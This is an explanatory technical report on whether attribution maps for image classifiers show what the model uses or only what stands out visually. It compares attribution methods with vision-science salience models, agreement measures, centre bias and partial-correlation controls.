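# Do attribution maps show a vision model's reasons or only what stands out in the image?

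## Two kinds of map that are both called saliency maps

An attribution map scores each pixel or region of an input image for its part in a model's output. People who build or audit image classifiers use these maps to judge what a classification was based on. Researchers usually draw them as heatmaps over the image, and *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes heatmaps as the most prevalent way to present region-by-region explanations. Most papers call attribution maps saliency maps, but vision scientists already used that name for maps of what catches the eye in a picture, which can look similar.

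Suppose a photograph shows a dull grey heron blending into brown reeds, next to a bright yellow warning sign with black lettering. A classifier (a neural network that names what a picture shows) outputs "heron". A program that models human vision would give its highest scores to the sign, using only the photograph. If the attribution map for "heron" also highlights the sign, there are two possible explanations, and both would produce the same heatmap. Perhaps the network used the sign, because many of the herons in its training photographs stood in one nature reserve with yellow signs. Or perhaps the network used the bird, and the attribution method's arithmetic gave the sign a high score because it is bright and sharp-edged.

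Real maps raise the same doubt. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of a dog beside a copy of the textbook. A standard network labelled the photograph "greyhound" with 35% probability. Two attribution methods highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while a third, Grad-CAM, highlighted only the book. Molnar thinks the Grad-CAM map makes no sense. He is probably right, but nobody had an independent record of what the network used to choose its label.

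### The eye's map and the model's map

*Visual Salience* (Itti, 2007) defines salience as the perceptual quality that makes some things stand out from their neighbours and grab attention at once. *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention* (Itti and Koch, 2001) stresses that salience depends on the surroundings. For example, a red dot stands out among green dots but not among red ones. Salience is also narrower than attention, which *Bottom-up Attention, Models of* (Borji, Tavakoli and Bylinskii, 2018) defines as everything that influences what an observer selects, including bottom-up influences, which come from the scene, and top-down ones, which come from the observer's expectations.

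A saliency map in this older sense gives each location a number for how conspicuous it is, whatever the reason. According to *Computational models* (2015), the purpose of a computational model is to transform an image into that map. The calculation doesn't involve a classifier, a label or a task. The term is still used this way. For example, *Understanding Visual Saliency of Outlier Items in Product Search* (2025) applies two such models to find product features that attract a shopper's eye.

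The machine-learning sense goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013). *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* computed what it called an image-specific class saliency map to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the network's score for a class. A network with different weights could produce a different ranking for the same photograph.

Simonyan and colleagues also expected the influential pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to find objects. In a 2013 localisation contest their method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, although they had not trained their network on object locations. That is a respectable result for finding objects, but it is weak evidence that the maps track the network's reasons, because the main object in a photograph is often what stands out anyway.

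The term "salience" was confusing even before this. *What Do You Mean by “Salience”?* (Traver, 2011) sorted its uses in computer vision into four: what catches the eye, what is distinctive enough to help a program match two images, what is likely to contain information relevant to a task, and what corresponds to a meaningful object. None of these uses refers to influence on a trained network's output.

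To distinguish the two maps, this report calls the machine-learning kind an *attribution map*. *Image salience* is how much a location stands out from its surroundings in brightness, colour, orientation or similar low-level features. A *salience model* is a vision-science model that computes a map of image salience, usually to predict where people look.

### Standing out, being informative, being used

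The word "salient" runs together three properties of an image region. A region may stand out. It may be *task-informative*, meaning that it has a statistical association with whatever the model learns to predict. Or the model may *use* it, meaning that a change to the region changes the output. Any of these can occur without the others, as the heron photograph shows with a little adjustment:

- The yellow sign stands out. If such signs appear equally often beside every species, it carries no information about the bird, and if the score stays put when someone paints the sign over, the network does not use it.
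- The reeds are drab, but herons stand in reeds more often than most birds do, so the reeds are informative. A network that has learned to go by the bill and neck may ignore them completely.
- A patch of blank sky neither stands out nor says anything about the species. Its brightness does reveal how strongly lit the photograph is, and a network could subtract that from the brightness of the plumage to recover the bird's true shade. Darken the patch and the output changes. (Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because it helps a prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.)

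An attribution map is supposed to show which parts of an image the model uses. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one per input feature, each giving that feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline input. The definition does not mention how conspicuous a feature is or whether it is associated with the correct label. A map is *faithful* when its scores match what the model uses.

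Researchers often check something easier, which is how much of a map falls inside the outline of the labelled object. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) uses this check, among other measures, to compare a new attribution method with older ones. The new method keeps most of its scores inside the outline, whereas several others, including SmoothGrad, spread into the background. But the outline only marks where the object is, and if a network relies on the background, a faithful map should highlight the background too. Sundararajan and colleagues made this objection years earlier with a picture of a cabbage butterfly, in which pixels on the leaf also received credit.

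Inside a network, too, the part of an image that produces the strongest response can differ from the part that most affects the classification. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph of a car and recorded how the classifier's output changed. The strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel. A heatmap of that feature's response would have highlighted the lettering, which shows what activated the layer most strongly but is a poor guide to what determined the label.

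Human readers do not reliably correct for this. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) trained networks on pictures with a caption written in the frame, and estimated separately that the networks relied far more on the picture than on the caption. It then showed 50 people attribution maps from two methods and asked whether the picture or the caption mattered more. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Whenever one method's maps conveyed the right answer, the other's did not.

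### How the methods compute their scores

Most of the methods below date from 2013 to 2017, and they are still in use. *CBM-Bench*, a benchmark from November 2026, uses three of them (Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and input times gradient) for its example maps. In what follows, $f(x)$ is the model's score for one class and $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$.

**Gradient.** The score of a pixel is the size of the slope of the class score at that pixel:

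$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest value across the colour channels. The slope measures only how much the output would change if the pixel changed very slightly, which doesn't establish whether the pixel mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 as $x$ goes to 2. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns $x$ no importance even though $x$ is the only variable.

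**Gradient times input** multiplies the signed slope by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, explain the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the pixel were set to zero. In the one-variable example, it fails as the plain gradient does, because an input of 2 times a slope of 0 is 0.

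**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat spot by starting from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, and fading in the real image along a straight line. They average the slopes along the way and multiply by the pixel's difference from the baseline:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral closely enough. In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. More generally, the scores add up to the change in the output, $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

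Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the example of $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each variable ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives everything to $x_2$. Neither result is wrong, because each explains the change in the model's output from a different baseline. The choice of baseline can also change how the maps look for photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a black baseline may give cleaner pictures of "edge" features.

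**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. For images the players are usually patches, and $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the patches in the set $S$ are visible and a reference value fills the rest. With $d$ patches in all, patch $i$ receives

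$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The SHAP score for patch $i$ is the average change in the model's score when that patch is uncovered, taken over all orders of uncovering the patches. Exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 patches, so programs estimate the average by sampling. SHAP scores also satisfy completeness, but they can differ from Integrated Gradients even on very simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value and so sets the output, while the Shapley rule gives each variable half. They call preferring one result over the other somewhat subjective.

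**Deconvolution and guided backpropagation.** Both methods send a signal backwards from the output to the pixels, much as the gradient does, and differ from it in what they let through at each ReLU. The gradient passes the signal wherever the unit's input was positive on the forward pass. Deconvolution, from Zeiler and Fergus, ignores the forward input and passes only positive backward signals. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, proposed, requires both. Four made-up units show the difference:

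| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Backward signal arriving | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gradient passes | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvolution passes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guided version gives noticeably sharper pictures, but Springenberg and colleagues are clear that neither modified rule computes a true gradient, so the pictures can't be read as gradients. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog together, the guided backpropagation map for "cat" was nearly identical to the one for "dog", which makes either map little help in explaining why the network chose that class.

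**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to break a classifier's decision down into contributions from single pixels. The method starts with the output score and hands it back layer by layer. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to what each one supplied:

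$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of input $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects it to unit $j$. Other versions of the rule stabilise the denominator or weight positive contributions more heavily. For the basic rule, Shrikumar and colleagues proved that LRP reduces to gradient times input when the network's operations are piecewise linear and the calculation includes the bias terms. The two methods can therefore produce the same map even though their rationales are quite different.

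**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju and colleagues stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each recording where in the image some learned feature is active. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, adds up the weighted grids and discards negative values:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

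where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. In the networks they tested the grid was 14 by 14, so for an input 224 pixels wide each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The cat and the dog do get different maps. The price is blurriness, and Guided Grad-CAM tries to win the detail back by multiplying the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map, which brings that method's problems along with its sharpness.

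**Occlusion and blurring** methods cover or blur a patch of the image, run the model again and record the drop in its score, $f(x) - f(x_{\text{patch covered}})$. Zeiler and Fergus used a grey square. In one of their pictures, the network's prediction was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left its ball in view. A related technique, D-RISE, scores many randomly masked copies of the image, and *HumanVQA* (2026) applies it to current vision-language models with up to 2,000 masks per map. Sundararajan and colleagues object that a photograph with a covered patch is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone.

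**Attention weights.** Most current vision-language models use a transformer, which cuts the image into patches. Each layer computes weights that set how much of each patch's content to mix into each position. The simplest map displays the weights from the output position to the image patches. Attention rollout multiplies the weights through successive layers. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) instead multiplies each weight by the positive part of the output's gradient with respect to that weight, then sums over layers. Sundararajan and colleagues warned, about an earlier kind of network, that attention is only one of the routes by which an input can influence an output. The same caution applies to transformers, because a raw weight measures how much of a patch enters the mix but not what later layers do with it.

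### What each method takes from the image

The methods differ in how directly the photograph itself enters the result.

| Method | What goes into the score | Runs the model on altered images? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope at each pixel | no |
| Gradient times input | slope × raw pixel value | no |
| Integrated Gradients | average slope × pixel's difference from the baseline | yes, faded copies |
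| LRP (basic rule) | weights × activations, with raw pixel values at the first layer | no |
| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation | backward signal with a modified ReLU rule | no |
| Grad-CAM | late-layer activations, weighted by gradients | no |
| Attention weights | mixing weights inside the network | no |
| SHAP, occlusion, blurring | change in the output when patches disappear | yes |

Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and basic LRP all have the pixel value as a factor, so the map can reproduce patterns from the image itself. If the baseline is black and coded as zero, a black pixel scores exactly zero however much the model depends on it. Sarpong and Commey say this confuses "important to the model" with "not equal to zero". Grad-CAM is too coarse to trace fine edges, but it can still highlight a conspicuous object, as it did with the book in Molnar's example. Occlusion and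 SHAP come closest to measuring what the model uses, because they change the image and record the effect on the output, but their results depend on what replaces the removed pixels.

A *model-blind baseline* is a map computed from the image without access to the network under study, by a salience model or a simple filter that marks edges. Comparing it with an attribution map shows how much of the attribution map could have been produced without the network. If the two agree closely, the attribution map by itself is poor evidence of what the network used. It could still be correct, because a network may well rely on bright, sharp-edged things.

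## Salience models as baselines, and how maps are compared

Model-blind baselines range from edge filters to simulations of the early stages of human vision. The choice matters because an attribution map that beats an edge filter may do no better than a good salience model. Researchers have used such baselines to test maps from image-captioning models and from agents that play Atari games. Their results also depend on how they measure agreement between maps, since some common measures give a high score to a plain blob in the middle of the picture.

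### The Itti-Koch model

The best-known salience model comes from Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*. Vision scientists usually call it the Itti-Koch model. Its parameters are fixed, so it needs no training data. The calculation has five steps:

1. Split the image into channels. One channel holds brightness, which is the average of the red, green and blue values. Four hold colours. The red channel, for example, is $r - (g+b)/2$ with negative values set to zero, so a white patch scores nothing. Four more channels come from filters that respond to edges at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°.
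2. Build an image pyramid for each channel, which is a stack of nine copies. Each copy is a blurred, half-width version of the one before, so the last is 1/256 of the original width.
3. Subtract a coarse copy from a fine one. For brightness, with $c$ as the fine scale and $s$ as the coarse one, this gives $|I(c) \ominus I(s)|$, where $\ominus$ means enlarging the coarse copy to the size of the fine one and subtracting point by point. The model uses $c = 2, 3, 4$ and $s = c+3, c+4$.
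4. Normalise each of the resulting maps, so that a map with one strong peak counts for more than a map with many similar peaks.
5. Add the maps up within brightness, colour and orientation, normalise the three totals, and average them.

Step 3 is the centre-surround difference, which imitates cells in the eye and early visual cortex that respond when a small spot differs from the area around it. A pixel at scale 2 summarises a block 4 pixels wide, and one at scale 5 summarises a block 32 pixels wide. The two blocks have the same colour deep inside a large plain sign, so the difference there is zero. The coarser pairs, which compare blocks 16 pixels wide with blocks up to 256 pixels wide, still detect the difference between the sign and the reeds around it. The six pairs of scales produce 42 maps: 6 for brightness, 12 for colour (red against green, and blue against yellow) and 24 for orientation.

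The normalisation in step 4 largely determines what stands out in the final map. It rescales each map to a common range, finds the highest peak $M$ and the average $\bar m$ of the other local peaks, and multiplies the whole map by $(M - \bar m)^2$. In a blue-yellow map of the photograph of the heron and the yellow sign, the sign is the only strong peak. If the range runs from 0 to 1 and the other peaks average 0.2, the multiplier is 0.8², or 0.64. In a map of vertical edges, every reed produces a peak, and if those average 0.9, the multiplier is 0.01. The sign therefore dominates the final map, although the reeds contain far more edges.

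For a 640 by 480 pixel photograph, the final map has 40 by 30 cells. The full model then simulates attention shifting from one peak to the next, but a baseline needs only the map.

Itti and colleagues checked that the model reproduces a classic laboratory result. When one item differed from all the others in colour, orientation, brightness or size, the model selected it first, however many other items there were. When only a combination of features set the target apart, such as a red horizontal bar among red vertical and green horizontal ones, the search took longer with every item added. People behave the same way in both cases. For natural photographs they had no objective reference and reported only that most of the selected locations were things of interest, such as faces, flags, people, buildings and vehicles. This is a loose test, but it matters later because it suggests that a program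 with no concept of an object often selects objects.

### Three cheaper baselines

Harel, Koch and Perona, in *Graph-Based Visual Saliency*, start from similar feature maps but replace the subtraction with a random walk. Their method is usually called GBVS. Imagine a walker who can step from any cell of a small feature map to any other. The chance of a step from cell $i$ to cell $j$ is proportional to

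$$w_{ij} = \left|\log\frac{M_i}{M_j}\right| \cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|i-j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $M_i$ is the feature value at cell $i$. The first factor is large when the two cells have different values, and the second is large when they lie close together. A process like this, in which the next step depends only on the current position, is a Markov chain. The score of a cell is the share of time that the walker spends there in the long run.

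An example with four neighbouring cells shows why this picks out oddities. Suppose three cells have the same value, one has a different value, and distance has no effect. Steps between equal cells have weight zero, so the walker must go from any of the three to the odd cell, then back to one of the three. It spends half its time in the odd cell and a sixth in each of the others. GBVS then runs a second random walk on the result, in which steps towards high-scoring cells are more likely. This concentrates the scores in fewer cells.

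Harel and colleagues tested the method on 749 versions of 108 greyscale nature photographs. GBVS scored 98% as high as other people's gaze did at predicting where a person looked, and the Itti-Koch model scored 84% as high. These percentages make the older model look better than it was, because its median score was 0.55 on a scale where guessing earns 0.5. They may also overstate how well GBVS measures salience. Cells in the middle of a grid are closer on average to all the other cells, so the walker visits them more often whatever the picture contains. People also tend to look near the middle of a photograph, which is known as centre bias. When Harel and colleagues multiplied the same preference for the centre into the older maps, it closed 90% of the gap for the 1998 version of Itti-Koch and 20% for a later version. Some of an attribution map's agreement with GBVS may therefore come from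 where things are in the frame, and running GBVS on a blank image gives an estimate of how much.

Spectral residual, which Hou and Zhang published in 2007, takes a different route. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). In most photographs the broad waves are strong and the fine ones weak, and the logarithm of the amplitude falls off fairly smoothly. The method treats that smooth trend as background and keeps whatever departs from it. The web page *Spectral Residual* gives the core of the program in five lines of code. They shrink the image to 64 by 64 grey pixels, take the log amplitude $L$ and the phase $P$, subtract from each value of $L$ the average of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, and transform back:

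$$R = L - \bar L_{3\times3}, \qquad S = \left|\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(e^{R + iP}\big)\right|^2$$

A final smoothing step produces the map. The method needs no training and, according to the same page, runs 10 to 20 times faster than methods that work directly on the image. Because it discards colour, a yellow sign exactly as bright as the reeds would stand out in the map only through its black lettering.

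Edge filters are cruder still. The Sobel filter estimates how steeply brightness changes at each pixel, and the Laplace filter compares a pixel with its four direct neighbours:

$$G_x = \begin{bmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\1&-4&1\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

For Sobel, the same grid turned on its side gives the vertical change $G_y$, and the edge strength is $\sqrt{G_x^2 + G_y^2}$. At a vertical border where brightness jumps from 0 to 1, Sobel gives 4 in the two columns of pixels that touch the border and 0 elsewhere. Laplace gives 1 on the dark side and −1 on the bright side, so people usually take its absolute value. Laplace gives zero on a gradual, even change from dark to light, where Sobel gives a nonzero value.

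These filters do not compare an edge with the rest of the picture, so every reed scores as highly as any other border of the same contrast. For 258 photographs, Itti and colleagues compared their salience map with a map of how much fine detail each patch contained, which is closer to what an edge filter measures. The two maps looked alike for most images. They differed where a large area was uniformly busy, as with speckle noise, because such an area is full of detail but nothing in it stands out. An edge filter and a salience model therefore often agree on ordinary photographs, and telling which of them an attribution map resembles requires images with busy backgrounds.

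### Bottom-up does not mean low-level

Descriptions of salience models often use "bottom-up" and "low-level" as if they meant the same thing. Schütt, Rothkegel and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling bottom-up vs. top-down and low-level vs. high-level influences*, separate the two. Bottom-up or top-down concerns the source of control, which can be the picture or the viewer's goal. Low-level or high-level concerns the kind of feature, from brightness, colour and contrast up to objects, faces and scene types. All four combinations occur:

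| | Low-level feature | High-level feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Bottom-up** | a yellow sign catches the eye among brown reeds | a face catches the eye of someone with no task |
| **Top-down** | someone who has lost a red folder checks each red patch | someone who wants a bus looks for a bus stop |

Schütt and colleagues also trace how the confusion arose. "Saliency" at first meant conspicuousness. Early computer models predicted gaze from simple contrast, so the word came to stand for low-level, bottom-up control of gaze. Later modellers added faces and objects because these improved the predictions, but kept the name. In computer vision, a "saliency model" is now any program that predicts from an image where people will look.

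Their own experiments suggest that simple contrast has little influence on where people look. They recorded the gaze of 105 people memorising 90 photographs and 10 people searching 25 photographs for small artificial targets. Low-level, bottom-up influence was mostly limited to the first eye movement. From about 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared, a model with object features predicted gaze better than models without them. During the search, the viewers' goal mostly overrode both low-level and object features. Gaze is therefore a poor substitute for image salience, and a program that predicts gaze very well must be using much more than contrast.

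Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2016) built one such program, DeepGaze II, on VGG-19, a network already trained to classify objects in photographs. They kept VGG-19's weights fixed and trained only a small "readout" network on top. At each location, the readout network combines 2,560 numbers from VGG-19's late layers into one score. It handles each location separately, so it cannot learn new shapes or patterns. Any information it uses about faces, text or objects comes from features that VGG-19 learned for classification.

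DeepGaze II is bottom-up in the sense that its only input is the image, with no task. But it uses VGG-19's learned features, not just low-level ones, so it is a bad baseline for testing whether an attribution map merely copies contrast. If an attribution map for VGG-19 closely matches DeepGaze II, both maps could be highlighting the bright, sharp-edged parts of the image, or they could equally be highlighting the object.

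The intensity-contrast model (ICF) removes most of this ambiguity. In *Understanding Low- and High-Level Contributions to Fixation Prediction* (2017), Kümmerer, Wallis and colleagues kept the readout design of DeepGaze II but replaced the VGG-19 features with 30 simple maps, none of which uses filters for edge orientation. They split the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels and blurred each at five widths, from 5 to 80 pixels, which gave 15 maps of local intensity. For local contrast, they subtracted each blurred version from the original, squared the difference and blurred it again, which gave 15 more.

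Kümmerer and colleagues scored each model by how much it improved on centre bias in predicting fixations, the points where the eyes rest. They expressed the improvement as a percentage of what other people's fixations on the same image could achieve. On the 1,003 photographs of a standard dataset, MIT1003, the Itti-Koch model reached 19%, ICF 37% and DeepGaze II 80%. (The 2016 paper gives 87% for DeepGaze II, on a subset of 463 of the images.) ICF uses no object features but scores about twice as high as Itti-Koch, which makes it the more demanding low-level baseline. It predicted gaze better than DeepGaze II on 94 of the images. In one, which shows a padlock on a printed page, DeepGaze II predicted that people would look at the text, but they looked at the padlock, which has higher contrast.

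ICF is an imperfect low-level control because its readout network, which was trained on human fixations, can give weight to simple features that happen to accompany things people find interesting. On one photograph, it gave high scores to skin against a dark background, whether the skin belonged to a face or a hand. Itti-Koch and the edge filters are not trained on fixations, so a careful study would also report one of them.

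### Measures of agreement

Suppose a researcher now has an attribution map and a baseline map of the same photograph, both resized to the same grid. The commonest way to compare them is the Pearson correlation, which treats the maps $a$ and $b$ as two long lists of pixel values:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula after replacing each value with its rank within its own map. The two can give very different results. For the five-pixel maps (100, 1, 2, 3, 4) and (100, 4, 3, 2, 1), the Pearson correlation is 0.999, because the one bright pixel dominates the calculation, but the Spearman correlation is exactly 0. Many attribution maps have a few very high scores and many low ones, so a study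 that reports only one of these correlations can mislead. Pearson mostly reflects whether the peaks coincide, while Spearman gives the ordering of thousands of nearly blank pixels as much weight as the peaks.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence treats each map as a probability distribution, with no negative values and a total of 1:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence is 0 for identical maps and has no upper limit, and lower is better. The order of the maps matters: if $p$ puts half its weight on each of two pixels and $q$ puts 90% on one and 10% on the other, $D(p\|q)$ is 0.51 but $D(q\|p)$ is 0.37. When $p$ is the fixation map, a smoothed map of where people's eyes rested, the measure heavily penalises a tested map $q$ that is almost empty in a place where people looked. Many attribution methods also produce negative scores, which a researcher has to drop or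 convert to absolute values before computing a KL divergence, and that choice alone can change the result.

Two further measures use the points where people looked. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales a map to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averages its values at those fixated points. An NSS of 2 means that the fixated points scored, on average, two standard deviations above the map's mean. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen fixated point has a higher score than a randomly chosen point elsewhere in the image. Guessing gives 50%. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every value in a map without negative scores doesn't change it. AUC can also be computed for attribution maps without gaze data, by comparing pixels inside an object's outline with pixels outside it.

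A map of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 values, so even a correlation of 0.02 between two maps would pass a standard significance test. But neighbouring pixels have similar values, so the map contains far fewer independent observations than pixels. It is safer to compute one correlation per image and treat the images as the sample.

### What the centre and the blur contribute

Photographers put their subject near the middle, and viewers look there. A smooth blob in the centre of the frame therefore partly agrees with fixation maps, object outlines and any attribution map that finds the object, even though it contains no information about the particular photograph. Borji and colleagues list this centre blob as a standard baseline for gaze prediction, along with a permutation control, which predicts fixations on one image using those from another chosen at random. The permutation control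 also works for attribution maps. If a map agrees with the salience of its own photograph hardly better than with the salience of other photographs, the agreement comes mostly from position.

The 2017 comparison by Kümmerer and colleagues shows how strong a baseline the centre is on MIT1003. All the models below include a fitted centre bias:

| Prediction | AUC | Shuffled AUC | NSS |
|---|---|---|---|
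| Centre bias alone | 79.6% | 50.0% | 1.22 |
| Itti-Koch | 82.3% | 64.1% | 1.41 |
| Intensity-contrast model | 84.4% | 70.1% | 1.74 |
| DeepGaze II | 88.3% | 77.7% | 2.48 |
| Other people's fixations | 89.9% | 81.2% | 2.82 |

A centre blob that ignores the image scores almost 80% on AUC, and the Itti-Koch model scores less than three points higher. Shuffled AUC corrects for this centre bias by drawing the comparison points from fixations on other images, which also cluster in the middle. The blob's score then falls to 50%, the same as guessing, and the differences between the models become much clearer.

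Blur also affects the correlation between maps. Two maps that each contain a single bright dot on a large dark background, with the dots ten pixels apart, have a correlation of about zero. If both maps are blurred with a Gaussian of width $\sigma$, the correlation becomes roughly $e^{-d^2/4\sigma^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the dots. For $\sigma = 10$ pixels this is 0.78, although the blur adds no information about either map. Gradient maps are speckled at the level of single pixels while Grad-CAM maps are smooth from the start, so Grad-CAM can correlate better with a fixation map or a salience model just because it is smoother. A fair comparison applies the same blur to every attribution map and to the baselines.

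No single setting of blur and centre bias is right for every measure. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017) showed this in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* by simulating fixations from a known distribution and deriving the best possible map for each measure from it. The maps looked very different, and each scored best on its own measure but worse than other maps on others. The table combines their results with an inference for Spearman correlation, which they did not cover.

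| Measure | Effect of blur | Effect of centre bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | best when the map has the extra blur used to make the fixation map | two centred maps correlate even if they share nothing else |
| Spearman | similar to Pearson, but less sensitive to peak height | strong, because the dim borders of both maps share low ranks |
| KL divergence | same optimum as Pearson; sharp maps with empty gaps do very badly | a map that leaves the middle empty does badly |
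| NSS | extra blur flattens the peaks and lowers the score | raises the score |
| AUC | matters only where it changes the order of pixels | raises the score |
| Shuffled AUC | as for AUC | lowers the score, so the best map has centre bias divided out |

The MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark (2019), a public leaderboard for gaze prediction, has adopted that paper's remedy. A team can submit a probability distribution over fixations, and the benchmark computes the best map for each measure. Attribution methods do not produce fixation probabilities, so they cannot use this remedy. The practical alternative is to report several measures and state the settings.

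Even the best gaze predictors depend on these settings. In *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025), Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge built a successor to DeepGaze on features from two newer networks, CLIP and DINOv2. The model set records on all three of the benchmark's datasets. On MIT300, the oldest dataset, its AUC is 89.4%, against 89.8% for an estimate based on other people's fixations. It exceeds that estimate on the other two datasets. The authors don't consider gaze prediction solved, since the model still misses some simple patterns that draw the eye, such as a broken circle, and they suspect that the estimate of human agreement is too low.

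Transfer to new data is a bigger weakness. A model trained on one gaze dataset lost around 40% of its information gain (its improvement over centre bias) on another, and training on four other datasets still left 58% of that loss. Adjusting fewer than 20 parameters, such as the strength of the centre bias, the amount of blur and the relative weight of large and small structures, then recovered about three quarters of the remainder, and 50 images were nearly enough to set them. So a good part of the difference between sets of fixation maps comes from how the experimenters chose and displayed the pictures. Comparing attribution maps with one gaze dataset therefore tests them against only one of several possible versions of "human attention".

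### Controlling for salience

The obvious next step is to ask how much an attribution map agrees with the relevant part of the image once salience is accounted for. Partial correlation does this. Let $A$ be the attribution map, $R$ a map of the task-relevant region (1 inside the object's outline and 0 outside, for instance) and $S$ a salience map. Then

$$r_{AR\cdot S} = \frac{r_{AR} - r_{AS}\,r_{RS}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{AS}^2}\,\sqrt{1 - r_{RS}^2}}$$

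Suppose that the attribution map correlates 0.5 with the region and 0.6 with salience, and that region and salience correlate 0.6 with each other. The result is

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.6 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{1-0.36}\,\sqrt{1-0.36}} = \frac{0.14}{0.64} \approx 0.22$$

If the map were only salience plus unrelated noise, its correlation with the region would be 0.36, the product in the numerator. The observed correlation is 0.5, so the map carries some information about the region beyond what salience supplies, but much less than the raw correlation implies. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation that the two maps have in common, which drops from 25% to about 5% once salience is controlled for.

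The partial correlation of 0.22 can understate how faithful the map is, because controlling for salience removes the agreement that comes from correctly marking a conspicuous object along with the agreement that comes from copying contrast. Suppose a network identifies herons by the bill, and the bill is the brightest thing in the photograph. A faithful attribution map must highlight the bill, and so will any salience model. If the region and salience now correlate 0.8, while the map still correlates 0.5 with the region and 0.6 with salience, the partial correlation falls to 0.04. Itti and colleagues found that most of the places their model selected were objects of interest, so this overlap is probably common in ordinary photographs.

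The control can also remove too little. For example, an attribution map could be an exact copy of the image's true salience, which correlates 0.6 with the region. The researcher's salience model might correlate only 0.7 with true salience, with errors unrelated to the region. The map would then correlate 0.6 with the region and 0.7 with measured salience, and the region would correlate 0.42 with measured salience. The partial correlation between map and region would be 0.47. This looks like solid evidence that the map tracks the region for reasons other than salience, even though the map contains only salience. A weaker baseline makes the problem worse, which is a good reason to use ICF as well as a Sobel filter.

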